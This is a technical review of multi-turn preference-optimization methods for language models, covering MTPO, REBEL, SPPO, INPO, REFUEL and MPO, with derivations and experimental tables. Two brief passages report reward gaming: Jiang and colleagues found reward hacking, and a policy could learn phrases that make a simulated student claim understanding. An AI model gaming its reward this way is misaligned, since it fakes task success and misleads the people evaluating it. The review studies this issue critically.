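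Earlier RLHF systems often had the critic estimate a value after every token. Shani and colleagues have it estimate one value per turn, so every token in a reply shares the same advantage. They justify this by the theory, which treats a whole reply as one action, and leave combining the two approaches to later research. Training typically runs at 0.1 steps per second on 16 of Google's TPU chips, so the 50,000 steps take about six days.

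### The penalty missing from the code

The exact update contains two penalties, one for distance from the reference policy $\mu$ and one for distance from the previous policy $\pi_t$. The neural version keeps only the first. Shani and colleagues dropped the second to simplify the method and save computation, as the neural version of Nash-MD had done. They argue that the penalty toward $\mu$ already keeps training stable, and they compare it to the fixed penalty in the follow-the-regularized-leader method.

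The comparison is loose because follow-the-regularized-leader chooses the policy that maximizes total payoff over all past rounds minus the penalty, while the neural loss uses only payoffs against the latest policy. Shani and colleagues expect that restoring the missing penalty would improve performance and stability.

The convergence proof depends on that penalty. Without it, an iteration that fully maximized the remaining objective would give

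$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{Q_t(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

In the game with strategies A, B and C, where $\mu$ gives each strategy an equal share and $\alpha = 0.1$, these updates never settle. Over the first five rounds, the most common strategy is A (67%), A (75%), C (64%), B (68%) and A (89%). The penalty for moving away from $\mu$ applies in every round but is too weak to stop the cycling.

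The neural version doesn't jump this far because each gradient step is small. But the learning rate limits how much the network's parameters change, and a small change in parameters can greatly alter the replies in some states. The theorem doesn't cover such steps, and it requires exact values. The experiments also keep the weight on $\mu$ in MTPO-$\tau$'s mixture fixed at 0.0375 instead of shrinking it. Experiments therefore have to show whether the neural version works.

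### Building Education Dialogue

In Education Dialogue, the model plays a teacher who has to explain a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. The teacher doesn't know whether the student prefers to learn through, for example, discussion, lectures or hands-on activities. The student may become rude, anxious or disengaged when the lesson doesn't suit them.

Shani and colleagues had Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest language model, write complete lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns. Gemini wrote both the teacher's and the student's turns at once to keep them consistent. Google Research's published *Education Dialogue Dataset* contains 40,000 lessons for training and 7,234 for testing. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller T5 models on lessons like these, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. All the methods they compare start from the fine-tuned teacher.

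They then had the two small models hold pairs of lessons, and Gemini Ultra picked the better lesson in each pair. They used these choices to train a preference model for MTPO and a Bradley-Terry reward model for multi-turn RLHF. According to Gemini's instructions, in a good lesson the teacher is clear and enthusiastic and encourages questions, and the student feels free to challenge ideas.

The instructions don't mention accuracy. In one sample lesson in the paper's appendix, the teacher lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War. Training on these preferences does little to discourage such mistakes unless Gemini penalizes them on its own.

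The starting teacher is also easy to improve on. The prompt for the original lessons gave the teacher only a small chance of success, and some teachers had instructions to blame the student or insist on their own method. In one lesson, a student asks to discuss the periodic table, and the teacher calls class discussions a waste of time. A policy can outperform many of these teachers by being polite and flexible, so comparisons between trained policies are more informative than comparisons with the starting model.

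### Single-turn baselines

To test whether judging whole lessons helps, Shani and colleagues also collected pairs of teacher replies to the same transcript and labelled them in two ways. In the first, Gemini predicted which reply would lead to a better lesson. In the second, the small models continued the lesson after each reply, and Gemini compared the finished lessons. The researchers trained one policy with RLHF and one with Nash-MD on each kind of label, which gave four single-turn baselines.

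Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, judged the main comparison of all the methods. Shani and colleagues report that its judgments correlate with Gemini Ultra's. Each win rate comes from 1,600 lessons and is averaged over three training runs of each method. Gemini Ultra then judged the strongest candidates on 1,000 lessons per comparison, using teachers with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

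| MTPO-τ against | Flan-T5 judge | Gemini judge, 770M | Gemini judge, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.7% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Single-turn RLHF, predicted effect | 64.6% | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| Single-turn RLHF, finished lessons | 63.4% | – | – |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 58.8% | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO | 56.1% | – | – |

The table gives a range because the paper's win rates are inconsistent. In the comparison between MTPO-$\tau$ and single-turn RLHF, the paper reports 95.1% for MTPO-$\tau$ and 6.9% for single-turn RLHF, which add up to 102% instead of 100%.

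### Judging lessons or replies

Multi-turn RLHF beat each of the four single-turn baselines on average. With Flan-T5 as the judge, it won 60.1% of comparisons with single-turn RLHF trained on predicted effects and 55.0% of those with Nash-MD trained on finished lessons. The standard deviations across pairs of training runs were 6.0 and 7.3 percentage points, so the advantage over Nash-MD could easily be chance. With Gemini as the judge, multi-turn RLHF won 54.8% of comparisons with single-turn RLHF at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion.

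Single-turn RLHF performed about equally well whether its labels were based on finished lessons or on predictions. The policy trained on finished lessons won 48.5% of comparisons with the one trained on predictions. Letting the conversation continue before judging two replies therefore brought no measurable benefit here, which complicates the argument that raters must see how a conversation turns out. The advantage of multi-turn training must come at least partly from something else.

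Shani and colleagues suggest two reasons. Labels based on finished lessons measure how good a reply was for the policy that continued those lessons, so they become outdated as training changes the policy. Single-turn labels also compare only replies to the same transcript, so they cannot show that a different opening would have avoided a bad situation.

### Why single-turn Nash training did worse

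Nash-MD did worse than RLHF when both used single-turn labels. In direct comparisons, RLHF won 62.8% of the time when both policies were trained on predicted effects and 56.8% when both were trained on finished lessons. Against the starting model, Nash-MD won 65.3% and 67.6% of comparisons, respectively, while RLHF won 83.6% and 80.3%.

Shani and colleagues conjecture that this comes from errors in the single-turn preference models, which are often wrong because the effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to predict. They suggest that Nash-MD moves toward the equilibrium of the inaccurate model, while RLHF stays closer to the starting policy and does less damage. Testing this would require measuring the models' accuracy and each policy's distance from $\mu$.

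If they are right, MTPO carries the same risk, because it too moves toward the equilibrium of its preference model.

### MTPO against multi-turn RLHF

Multi-turn RLHF uses the same update as MTPO, so comparing against this baseline best isolates the effect of the game. Gemini judged MTPO-$\tau$ the winner over multi-turn RLHF in 71.2% of lessons with the smaller teacher and 86.1% with the larger one. With 1,000 lessons per comparison, chance in the choice of lessons could shift these figures by only about three points. Differences between training runs matter more. In the Flan-T5 comparison, plain MTPO had a win rate of 56.7% against multi-turn RLHF, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and MTPO-$\tau$ had a win rate of 58.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

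Shani and colleagues say they expected this advantage because the preferences in Education Dialogue don't come from a score. However, their win rates contain no cycle. All eight policies can be ranked so that each beats every policy below it, with MTPO-$\tau$ first and the starting model last. Preferences within individual lessons might still form cycles that disappear in these averages, but the results give no direct evidence that cycles explain MTPO's advantage.

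The methods also had different settings. Shani and colleagues generated one conversation per opening for RLHF and two for MTPO, and trained on all of them. If the batch size of 16 counts openings, RLHF trained on 800,000 conversations over the full run and MTPO on 1.6 million. The penalty strength $\alpha$ was 0.01 for RLHF, 0.005 for MTPO and 0.0025 for MTPO-$\tau$. They reasonably searched the same six values of $\alpha$ for each method, but for MTPO-$\tau$ they also chose among four mixing weights, and its weaker penalty may have let it move farther toward conversations the judge prefers. A comparison at equal distance from $\mu$ and with equal numbers of conversations would separate these effects from the benefit of the game.

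### Car Dealer

The second environment, Car Dealer, has a known reward. It is part of LMRL-Gym, a set of multi-turn tasks for training language models, and the model plays a dealer who tries to sell a car for as much as possible. Shani and colleagues used the published conversations to fine-tune 770-million-parameter T5 models as dealer and customer. Flan-T5 extracts the sale price, if there was a sale, from each finished conversation. For preference-based training, a Bradley-Terry formula turns the prices from two conversations into the probability that one is better than the other.

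| Source of feedback | Method | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, during training | Reinforcement learning on price | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| Exact, during training | MTPO on comparisons | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| Model learned from comparisons | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |
| Model learned from comparisons | MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

The averages cover five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. When both methods had exact feedback, MTPO earned nearly as high an average price as reinforcement learning. Shani and colleagues describe the two as equally good, but the difference of 1.3 is probably too large to be chance, judging by the confidence intervals. A small gap is unsurprising because winning more comparisons doesn't necessarily mean earning a higher average price when customers respond unpredictably.

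With learned models, MTPO earned 5.4 more than multi-turn RLHF. Preference cycles cannot explain this difference because the true preferences follow a Bradley-Terry score exactly. Reinforcement learning on the true price reached 58.4, so RLHF's lower result is probably due to its learned reward model. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model generalizes better, perhaps because it doesn't depend on which policy produced the training data.

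A more accurate learned judge could also account for part of MTPO's advantage in Education Dialogue. In Car Dealer, MTPO unexpectedly did better with a learned preference model (58.6) than with the exact preferences the model was meant to imitate (57.1), possibly because the learned model gives smoother probabilities, which are easier to train on. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Small models, simulated students and AI judges

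Shani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that the T5 models are small and the environments artificial. The larger teacher has 3 billion parameters, and the T5 family was already several years old in 2024. MTPO-$\tau$'s lead over multi-turn RLHF was larger with the larger model, but two sizes are too few to predict the result with a current model. A stronger starting model might already adapt to the student, leaving less for either method to improve.

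The student is a T5 model fine-tuned to imitate students written by Gemini. A policy can learn to produce the phrases that trigger statements of understanding from this model, and a real student might not respond the same way. The experiments also didn't test what the students had learned. They therefore show that MTPO can plan a conversation with a predictable simulated user, but not that it teaches well.

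Gemini Ultra wrote the original lessons, labeled the training comparisons and judged the final results. Shani and colleagues justify leaving humans out by saying that their goal was to match Gemini's preferences, so human ratings would measure success only indirectly. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since every method had the same target, but it doesn't support conclusions about what people would prefer. The size of MTPO-$\tau$'s lead over multi-turn RLHF also depends on the judge. It was much smaller when the judge was Flan-T5, which did not label the training data, than when it was Gemini.

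None of the baselines uses offline multi-turn DPO. Shani and colleagues distinguish their method from token-level versions of DPO, which don't handle text that the user writes between the model's turns. That distinction is correct, but it doesn't replace an experimental comparison. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, describes extending DPO's objective across a whole dialogue as straightforward. The stored pairs of lessons that trained the preference model could also have trained such a baseline. The omission is understandable because the most closely related DPO methods appeared in the same year as MTPO. Without that baseline, however, the experiments can't show whether online training was worth the extra resources.

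### Later work

Searches of arXiv and the web covering 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of MTPO and no application of it to a current language model. The searches were not exhaustive, and companies may use similar methods without publishing them. Later papers do cite the work, including *MUSIC* and *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025). Google's repository for the Education Dialogue data became read-only on January 1, 2026.

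Other researchers have since used similar environments. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor with reinforcement learning against a simulated student working on a specific problem. In half of the conversations, the student begins with an attempted solution, which may be wrong. In the other half, the tutor begins and draws a solution out of the student. The tutor can also plan its reply in text that the student doesn't see.

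In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use self-play to mean that one model plays every participant in the same conversation, whereas MTPO compares two separate conversations. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on scenarios in which two characters pursue their own goals, such as agreeing on a price. At the end of each conversation, GPT-5 scored each participant on criteria such as achieving the goal and maintaining the relationship.

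Jiang and colleagues combine values for turns and tokens because spreading one final reward over every token in a long conversation makes the advantages noisy. They first estimate an advantage for each turn, then use it as the reward at the end of that turn when they estimate advantages for its tokens. In conversations with the untrained model, their model scored higher than one trained with rewards for single utterances. They also found cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Their method's success supports multi-turn training on larger models but not MTPO's central claim, because the method trains on scores instead of comparisons and doesn't look for the equilibrium of a preference game.

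## Replacing the critic with regression

MTPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and when the policy is a large language model, the critic is often another network of the same size. With the Adam optimizer and mixed-precision arithmetic, a common setup, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory, because the system stores gradients and running averages as well as the parameter. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the policy and the critic take 128 GB each, while the reference policy and the preference model take 16 GB each. Removing the critic cuts the total from 288 GB to 160 GB. Both totals exclude the memory used to process text.

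A critic also makes systematic errors, which the convergence proof for MTPO assumes are absent. Several methods avoid both problems by training the policy directly to satisfy the mirror descent formula.

### The normalizing constant

For a single reply with a fixed score $r$, a mirror descent step from the current policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, r(x,y) - \log Z_t(x).$$

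One could solve the second equation by regression, adjusting the new policy until its log-ratio matches the right-hand side. The obstacle is $Z_t(x)$, which averages $e^{\eta r}$ over every reply the policy might give. When $\eta$ is small, $\log Z_t(x)/\eta$ is close to the policy's average score in that state, which is the quantity a critic estimates.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, remove the constant as DPO does, by subtracting the equations for two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt. The REBEL loss is the squared error in what remains:

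$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

In the earlier example, a step with $\eta = 1$ moved two equally likely replies with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 to probabilities of 55% and 45%. Their log-ratios are 0.095 and −0.105, which differ by 0.2, just as the scores do.

If the loss is zero for every pair, the policy is the mirror descent solution. The log-ratio minus $\eta r$ is then the same for all replies to a prompt, and only one value of this constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A real network fits the differences only approximately, and only for replies similar to those in its training samples.

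The main baseline for REBEL was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses a critic. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts with 2.8-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 63.1% for a version of DPO trained on fresh samples. REBEL also used less time and memory than PPO. Its final policy was slightly farther from the reference policy, with a divergence of 29.0 compared with PPO's 27.2, which may explain part of its lead.

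### SPPO sets the constant to a fixed value

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the win rate against the current policy as the score and replace $\log Z_t(x)$ with $\eta/2$. Their method, SPPO, is separate from the similarly named SPO. Its loss for a single reply is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big]\right)^2.$$

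SPPO makes replies that win more than half their comparisons more likely and the others less likely. It estimates the win rates by sampling several replies to each prompt and comparing every pair, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of replies.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that one reply in every pair is certain to win and that each reply is equally likely to be the winner. Taken literally, this would give every reply a win rate near one half against a large sample, so there would be nothing to learn. A better justification is that a policy wins half the time against itself on average, so $\log Z_t(x)$ is close to $\eta/2$ when steps are small.

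In the game with strategies A, B and C, the approximation matters when the step is large. Starting from equal shares, the true constant for $\eta = 1$ is 0.503, close to the assumed 0.5. For $\eta = 10$ it is 5.31 instead of 5, and SPPO's targets correspond to shares of 91%, 33% and 12%, which add up to more than 100%. The policy with the lowest average loss plays A 61% of the time, B 28% and C 11%. The exact update gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, so the fixed constant shortens the step.

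Wu and colleagues accept this error to avoid a weakness of losses that use only differences between log-ratios. Suppose the target difference between the log-ratios of a chosen and a rejected reply is 1. A policy can meet it by making the chosen reply 37% as likely as before and the rejected reply 14% as likely, and moving the lost probability to replies outside the data. SPPO penalizes the fall in the chosen reply's probability because it sets a separate target for each log-ratio, here +1/2 and −1/2. The objection is strongest when there are few pairs per prompt, because a policy that fits every possible pair has no replies outside the data to move probability to.

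SPPO's convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, whose exploitability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The loss has no penalty that pulls the policy toward $\mu$, so the theory does not rule out the latest policy circling the equilibrium.

### INPO learns from wins and losses

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keep the penalty and also avoid estimating win rates. Their method, INPO, is for single replies, where the mirror descent step is the same as MTPO's. For two replies to a prompt $x$, define

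$$\Delta_t(\pi; y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} - \alpha\eta\log\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)} - (1-\alpha\eta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}.$$

For the exact update, this quantity equals $\eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)]$. INPO replaces the two unknown win rates with the result of one comparison. It samples both replies from $\pi_t$, asks which is better, and minimizes

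$$\Big(\Delta_t(\pi; y^w, y^l) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that, averaged over many pairs, this loss differs from the loss with true win rates only by a constant, so both have the same minimizer. The substitution works because each reply is a random opponent for the other. The result of one comparison is therefore evidence about both replies' win rates, and a target of $\eta$ would make the step twice as large as intended.

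The averaging also works when preferences are cyclic. In the game with A, B and C, A loses 60% of its direct comparisons with C. If all three start with equal shares, the regression still raises A's share relative to C's, because A wins 60% of its comparisons overall and C wins 40%.

INPO performed well on single-turn benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-controlled win rate was 42.6%, compared with 32.8% for SPPO and 28.5% for iterative DPO, all using the same preference model. Most of INPO's lead over iterative DPO remained when the labels came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. INPO then reached 37.6% and iterative DPO 28.3%. The experiments trained on the best and worst of eight replies instead of two random ones, so the proof that the losses are equivalent does not cover them. Selecting those replies by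 tournament took 11 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar pairwise difference but splits training into two loops. The inner loop takes many self-play steps while the anchor policy stays fixed, and the outer loop then replaces the anchor with the result.

All these losses depend on which replies the policy samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which INPO almost never samples an informative reply. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the paper's bound implies at least a 90% chance that the policy is still a fixed distance from equilibrium after 1.8 billion sampled pairs. This is a worst case, but it shows that fresh samples alone do not guarantee adequate exploration. The paper adds a second policy that targets poorly covered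 parts of the game.

### REFUEL completes the same conversation twice

Gao and colleagues, in *Regressing the Relative Future*, extend the REBEL loss to conversations. Their method is called REFUEL, and each training example takes four steps:

1. Pick a turn $h$ at random, and let the current policy talk with the user until that turn.
2. Sample two replies, $y_h$ and $y'_h$, to the same transcript $x_h$.
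3. Continue separately after each reply, with the current policy and the user completing both conversations.
4. Score the finished conversations with a reward model, and regress the difference in log-ratios on the difference in scores.

The loss is

$$\left(\frac{\rho(y_h) - \rho(y'_h)}{\eta} - \big[r(x_{H+1}) - r(x'_{H+1})\big]\right)^2, \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x_h)}{\pi_t(y \mid x_h)}.$$

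The exact step would use the difference between the two replies' Q-values. REFUEL doesn't have these values, but the score of each finished conversation equals the reply's Q-value on average. Squared-error regression fits the average of noisy targets, so the expected solution is the same as with the exact Q-values.

In the tutoring example, suppose the reward is 1 if the student understands, 0.5 if the student copies the method, and 0 if the student gives up. Asking how the student got the answer has an expected reward of 0.7, and explaining at once has 0.6. A single pair of one question and one explanation may be misleading, for instance if the student gives up after the question and copies the method after the explanation. It would take about 80 pairs for the difference of 0.1 to reach twice its standard error. A good critic could reduce this noise, so REFUEL avoids the critic's memory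 use and bias but has more variable targets.

The shared transcript removes differences caused by earlier turns, but it requires a user who can return to an earlier point in the conversation. A simulated user can do this easily, whereas a real person cannot answer each of two replies as if the other had never happened. MTPO instead needs two conversations from the same opening, which different people could supply.

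### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for REFUEL assumes that the regression's average squared error is at most $\epsilon$ on conversations from the current policy, measured against the true difference in Q-values. It compares the learned policies with any other policy $\pi^\dagger$ that the training conversations cover. If $d_h^\pi(x)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $x$ at turn $h$, the two coverage coefficients are

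$$C_s = \max_{t,h,x} \frac{d_h^{\pi^\dagger}(x)}{d_h^{\pi_t}(x)}, \qquad C_y = \max_{t,h,x,y} \frac{\pi^\dagger(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}.$$

The first is large if $\pi^\dagger$ often reaches states that the current policy rarely visits. The second is large if it often gives replies that the current policy rarely gives. If both are finite, training starts from a uniformly random policy and $\eta$ is suitable, then at least one of the $T$ policies satisfies

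$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi_t) \le O\!\left(H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \epsilon}\right),$$

where $J$ is the expected final reward. More iterations shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

Coverage can be very poor in long conversations. A state contains the whole transcript, so $d_h^{\pi^\dagger}(x)/d_h^{\pi_t}(x)$ is the product of the probability ratios for all earlier replies. If $\pi^\dagger$ is ten times as likely as the current policy to give the right reply at each of five turns, $C_y$ is 10 and $C_s$ is 10,000. If we ignore the hidden constant, keeping the second term below 0.05 would require an average squared error of about one billionth.

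The guarantee is still more realistic than MTPO's because it allows an imperfect regression instead of exact Q-values, but it is weaker because it ensures only that a good policy appears at some point during training. The uniformly random start is also unrealistic for a language model, and the experiments instead begin with a trained chat model.

Gao and colleagues identify another advantage of using differences. A critic must learn how good each state is, which may be a complicated function of the transcript, while REFUEL only has to learn how replies in the same state differ in value. They construct an example in which a simple class of policies can fit these differences perfectly, but the matching class of linear functions has a mean squared error of 1 when fitted to the Q-values themselves.

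### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it on reasoning problems from the UltraInteract dataset, in conversations of up to five turns. Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored the finished conversations. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the starting model on 500 test conversations.

| Win rate against the starting model (%) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
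|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, stored data | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, any turn, new endings to stored transcripts | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, any turn, new endings to stored transcripts | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, last turn, new conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second iteration | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
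| Llama-3.1-70B-it, without this training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Like REFUEL, the version of REBEL that generates new endings for stored transcripts trains on any turn, and it uses the same loss. The main difference is that REFUEL generates the earlier turns with the current policy. This raised the average win rate from 54.2% to 56.6%, with the gain concentrated in the last three turns. That pattern fits the covariate shift explanation, although the choice of test conversations alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

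Gao and colleagues emphasize that their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations. It led by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 points at turn 5, but the larger model had the higher average.

DPO on stored data lost to its starting model from the second turn onward. However, its loss covered only the last reply, so the result doesn't show how DPO would perform with a loss over whole stored conversations. Gao and colleagues also left out methods with a critic because of their memory requirements, so the experiment doesn't compare REFUEL with MTPO.

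In a simpler test, the user's questions came from existing dialogues and didn't depend on the model's answers. REFUEL beat the starting model in 79.6% of UltraInteract conversations, compared with 73.4% for REBEL trained on the last turn of new conversations. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% and REBEL won 80.2%.

### From a fixed reward to a win rate

REFUEL and MTPO both take mirror descent steps on Q-values, but REFUEL maximizes a fixed reward, while MTPO seeks a Nash equilibrium. If that reward is a Bradley-Terry score, it cannot represent preference cycles, so REFUEL has the same limitation as multi-turn RLHF.

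The REFUEL procedure can be adapted to the preference game. The following is a derivation from the two methods rather than a published algorithm. The MTPO update satisfies

$$\Delta_t(\pi_{t+1}; y_h, y'_h) = \eta\,\big[Q_t(x_h, y_h) - Q_t(x_h, y'_h)\big],$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the same expression as in INPO, with the transcript $x_h$ as the prompt. To estimate the Q-values, the algorithm would complete the conversation after each reply, as in REFUEL. It would also have the current policy hold a third conversation from the original opening, with its own user. If that conversation ends in $z$, define

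$$G = P(x_{H+1} \succ z) - \alpha \sum_{k=h+1}^{H} \log\frac{\pi_t(y_k \mid x_k)}{\mu(y_k \mid x_k)},$$

and define $G'$ in the same way for the other reply. The sum estimates the later KL penalties. The penalty at turn $h$ is the same for both replies and cancels. The regression would then minimize

$$\big(\Delta_t(\pi; y_h, y'_h) - \eta\,[G - G']\big)^2.$$

On average, $G - G'$ equals the difference in Q-values, so an exact regression would reproduce the MTPO update, and MTPO's convergence theorem would apply. If the regression were inexact, the REFUEL theorem would not apply directly, because the payoff changes whenever the policy changes.

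The third conversation is necessary if the aim is MTPO's equilibrium. Comparing the two completed conversations with each other, as INPO does with two replies, would take less computation, but it works only at the first turn, where each conversation is a fair sample of what the current policy does from the opening. At later turns, both conversations share the same earlier messages, so the opponent no longer starts from the beginning. In the example of the rude tutor, the regression would then favor the apology instead of the joke.

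A non-exhaustive search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no dialogue method that uses this exact loss. Nan and colleagues regress on differences in win rate against the current policy, but for single replies. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies mirror descent to whole trajectories that a judge compares only by their final result, but these trajectories are the steps a diffusion model takes to produce an image. The closest work on dialogue is *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025), which ranks complete conversations by their win rates against others and also uses win rates to estimate Q-values.

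## Comparisons at every turn and interactions without a fixed end

In MTPO's game, a rater compares two conversations once, after both have ended, and every conversation has the same number of turns. Two later papers change these rules. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (preprint, February 2025; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) adds a comparison after every turn. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed end and compares how two policies do on average over an unlimited interaction.

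### A verdict after every turn

The two policies still hold separate conversations from the same opening. After each turn, the rater compares the two transcripts up to and including the latest replies, and the first player's payoff is the expected number of comparisons it wins:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} P\big((x_h,y_h) \succ (x'_h,y'_h)\big)\Big].$$

This payoff lies between 0 and $H$, and a policy that plays against itself gets $H/2$. In the preprint it contains no KL penalty.

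Each comparison covers the whole transcript so far, so the first reply affects all $H$ comparisons and the last reply affects only one. A mistake at the start of a five-turn conversation can therefore count against the model five times. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* presents this as an advantage. It argues that if two conversations are similar overall, the one that starts better should get more credit, because people usually master simple, early tasks before harder ones. This reasoning suits a mathematical solution, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. It is less convincing for a conversation, since a user who gets the right answer in the end may not mind a clumsy start.

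The paper's other reason is practical. More verdicts give the algorithm more data, and they show where a conversation went wrong.

However, early verdicts can mislead, as Shani and colleagues argued about judging single replies. In the tutoring example, 70% of raters prefer an immediate explanation to a question after one turn. But if a tutor asks how the student got the answer and then always corrects the faulty step, the finished lessons win 68.8% of comparisons with those of a tutor who explains at once. Adding the two verdicts gives the explaining tutor $0.7 + 0.312 = 1.012$ and the asking tutor $0.3 + 0.688 = 0.988$. Explaining also beats asking and then writing out the solution. Always explaining is therefore the equilibrium of the game with two verdicts, even though its finished lessons usually lose to those of the tutor who asks and then corrects the faulty step.

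The result would change if the lesson continued and the student kept showing understanding. With a third comparison that also favored the asking tutor 68.8% of the time, that tutor would win 1.676 of three comparisons on average and the other 1.324. The harm done by early comparisons depends on how many comparisons come before a good reply's benefit appears and how many come after.

### MPO

The preprint's first algorithm is Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO). It needs a Q-function that counts all the remaining comparisons:

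$$\bar Q_t(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\sum_{k=h}^{H} P\big((x_k,y_k) \succ (x'_k,y'_k)\big) \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h\Big].$$

As in MTPO, the opponent is a copy of the current policy that starts from the opening, and a version of the value difference lemma divides the game into one problem per state. MPO takes a mirror descent step at each state:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta \bar Q_t(x,y)}.$$

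Without MTPO's pull toward $\mu$, the latest policy can circle the equilibrium, so the guarantee covers only the average of all the policies. If the starting policy gives every reply a probability of at least $\mu_{\min}$, the average policy has an exploitability of at most $\epsilon$ after

$$\frac{16\,H^4 \log(1/\mu_{\min})}{\epsilon^2}$$

updates. The bound for SPO, the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, grows with $H^2$ instead of $H^4$. Most of this difference comes from the units, because SPO's payoff is at most 1 and MPO's can reach $H$. If we fix the error per turn, $\epsilon/H$, both bounds grow with $H^2$.

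### The optimistic step

The second algorithm, Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), tries to respond to the next opponent instead of the current one. It assumes that the opponent will keep changing as it did in the last round. For a single reply, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\Big(\eta\big[2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

If a reply's win rate fell from 50% to 47% in the last round, OMPO treats it as 44%. When the opponent stops changing, the two win rates are equal and the formula becomes ordinary mirror descent.

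In the game with strategies A, B and C and $\eta = 1$, the first step from equal shares is an ordinary step because there is no earlier opponent. It leaves the policy at a distance of 0.137 from the equilibrium and changes the strategies' win rates from 60%, 50% and 40% to 60.3%, 47.3% and 40.4%. The optimistic step extrapolates these rates to 60.6%, 44.7% and 40.8%. An ordinary second step would increase the distance to 0.140, but the optimistic step reduces it to 0.134, and another optimistic step reduces it to 0.131.

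The extragradient method behind EGPO has a similar effect but calculates two sets of win rates in every round. The optimistic method calculates one set and reuses the one from the previous round. L. D. Popov described an early version in 1980, and online learning researchers developed it further in the 2010s. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues apply it to language models that give single replies.

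### Rewriting the game in visit frequencies

This extrapolation works for single replies because a reply's win rate is an average weighted by the opponent's shares. If the shares change by twice as much, so does the win rate. In a conversation, the payoff depends on products of reply probabilities from several turns, so it doesn't change linearly when all of them change at once.

OMPO therefore describes a policy by its visit frequencies. The frequency $d_h(x,y)$ is the probability that the conversation is in state $x$ at turn $h$ and the model gives reply $y$. For a given opening, the payoff is then

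$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{x,y} \sum_{x',y'} d_h(x,y)\, d'_h(x',y')\, P\big((x,y) \succ (x',y')\big),$$

which is again a weighted average for each player. In effect, the conversation game now has the same form as the game with A, B and C.

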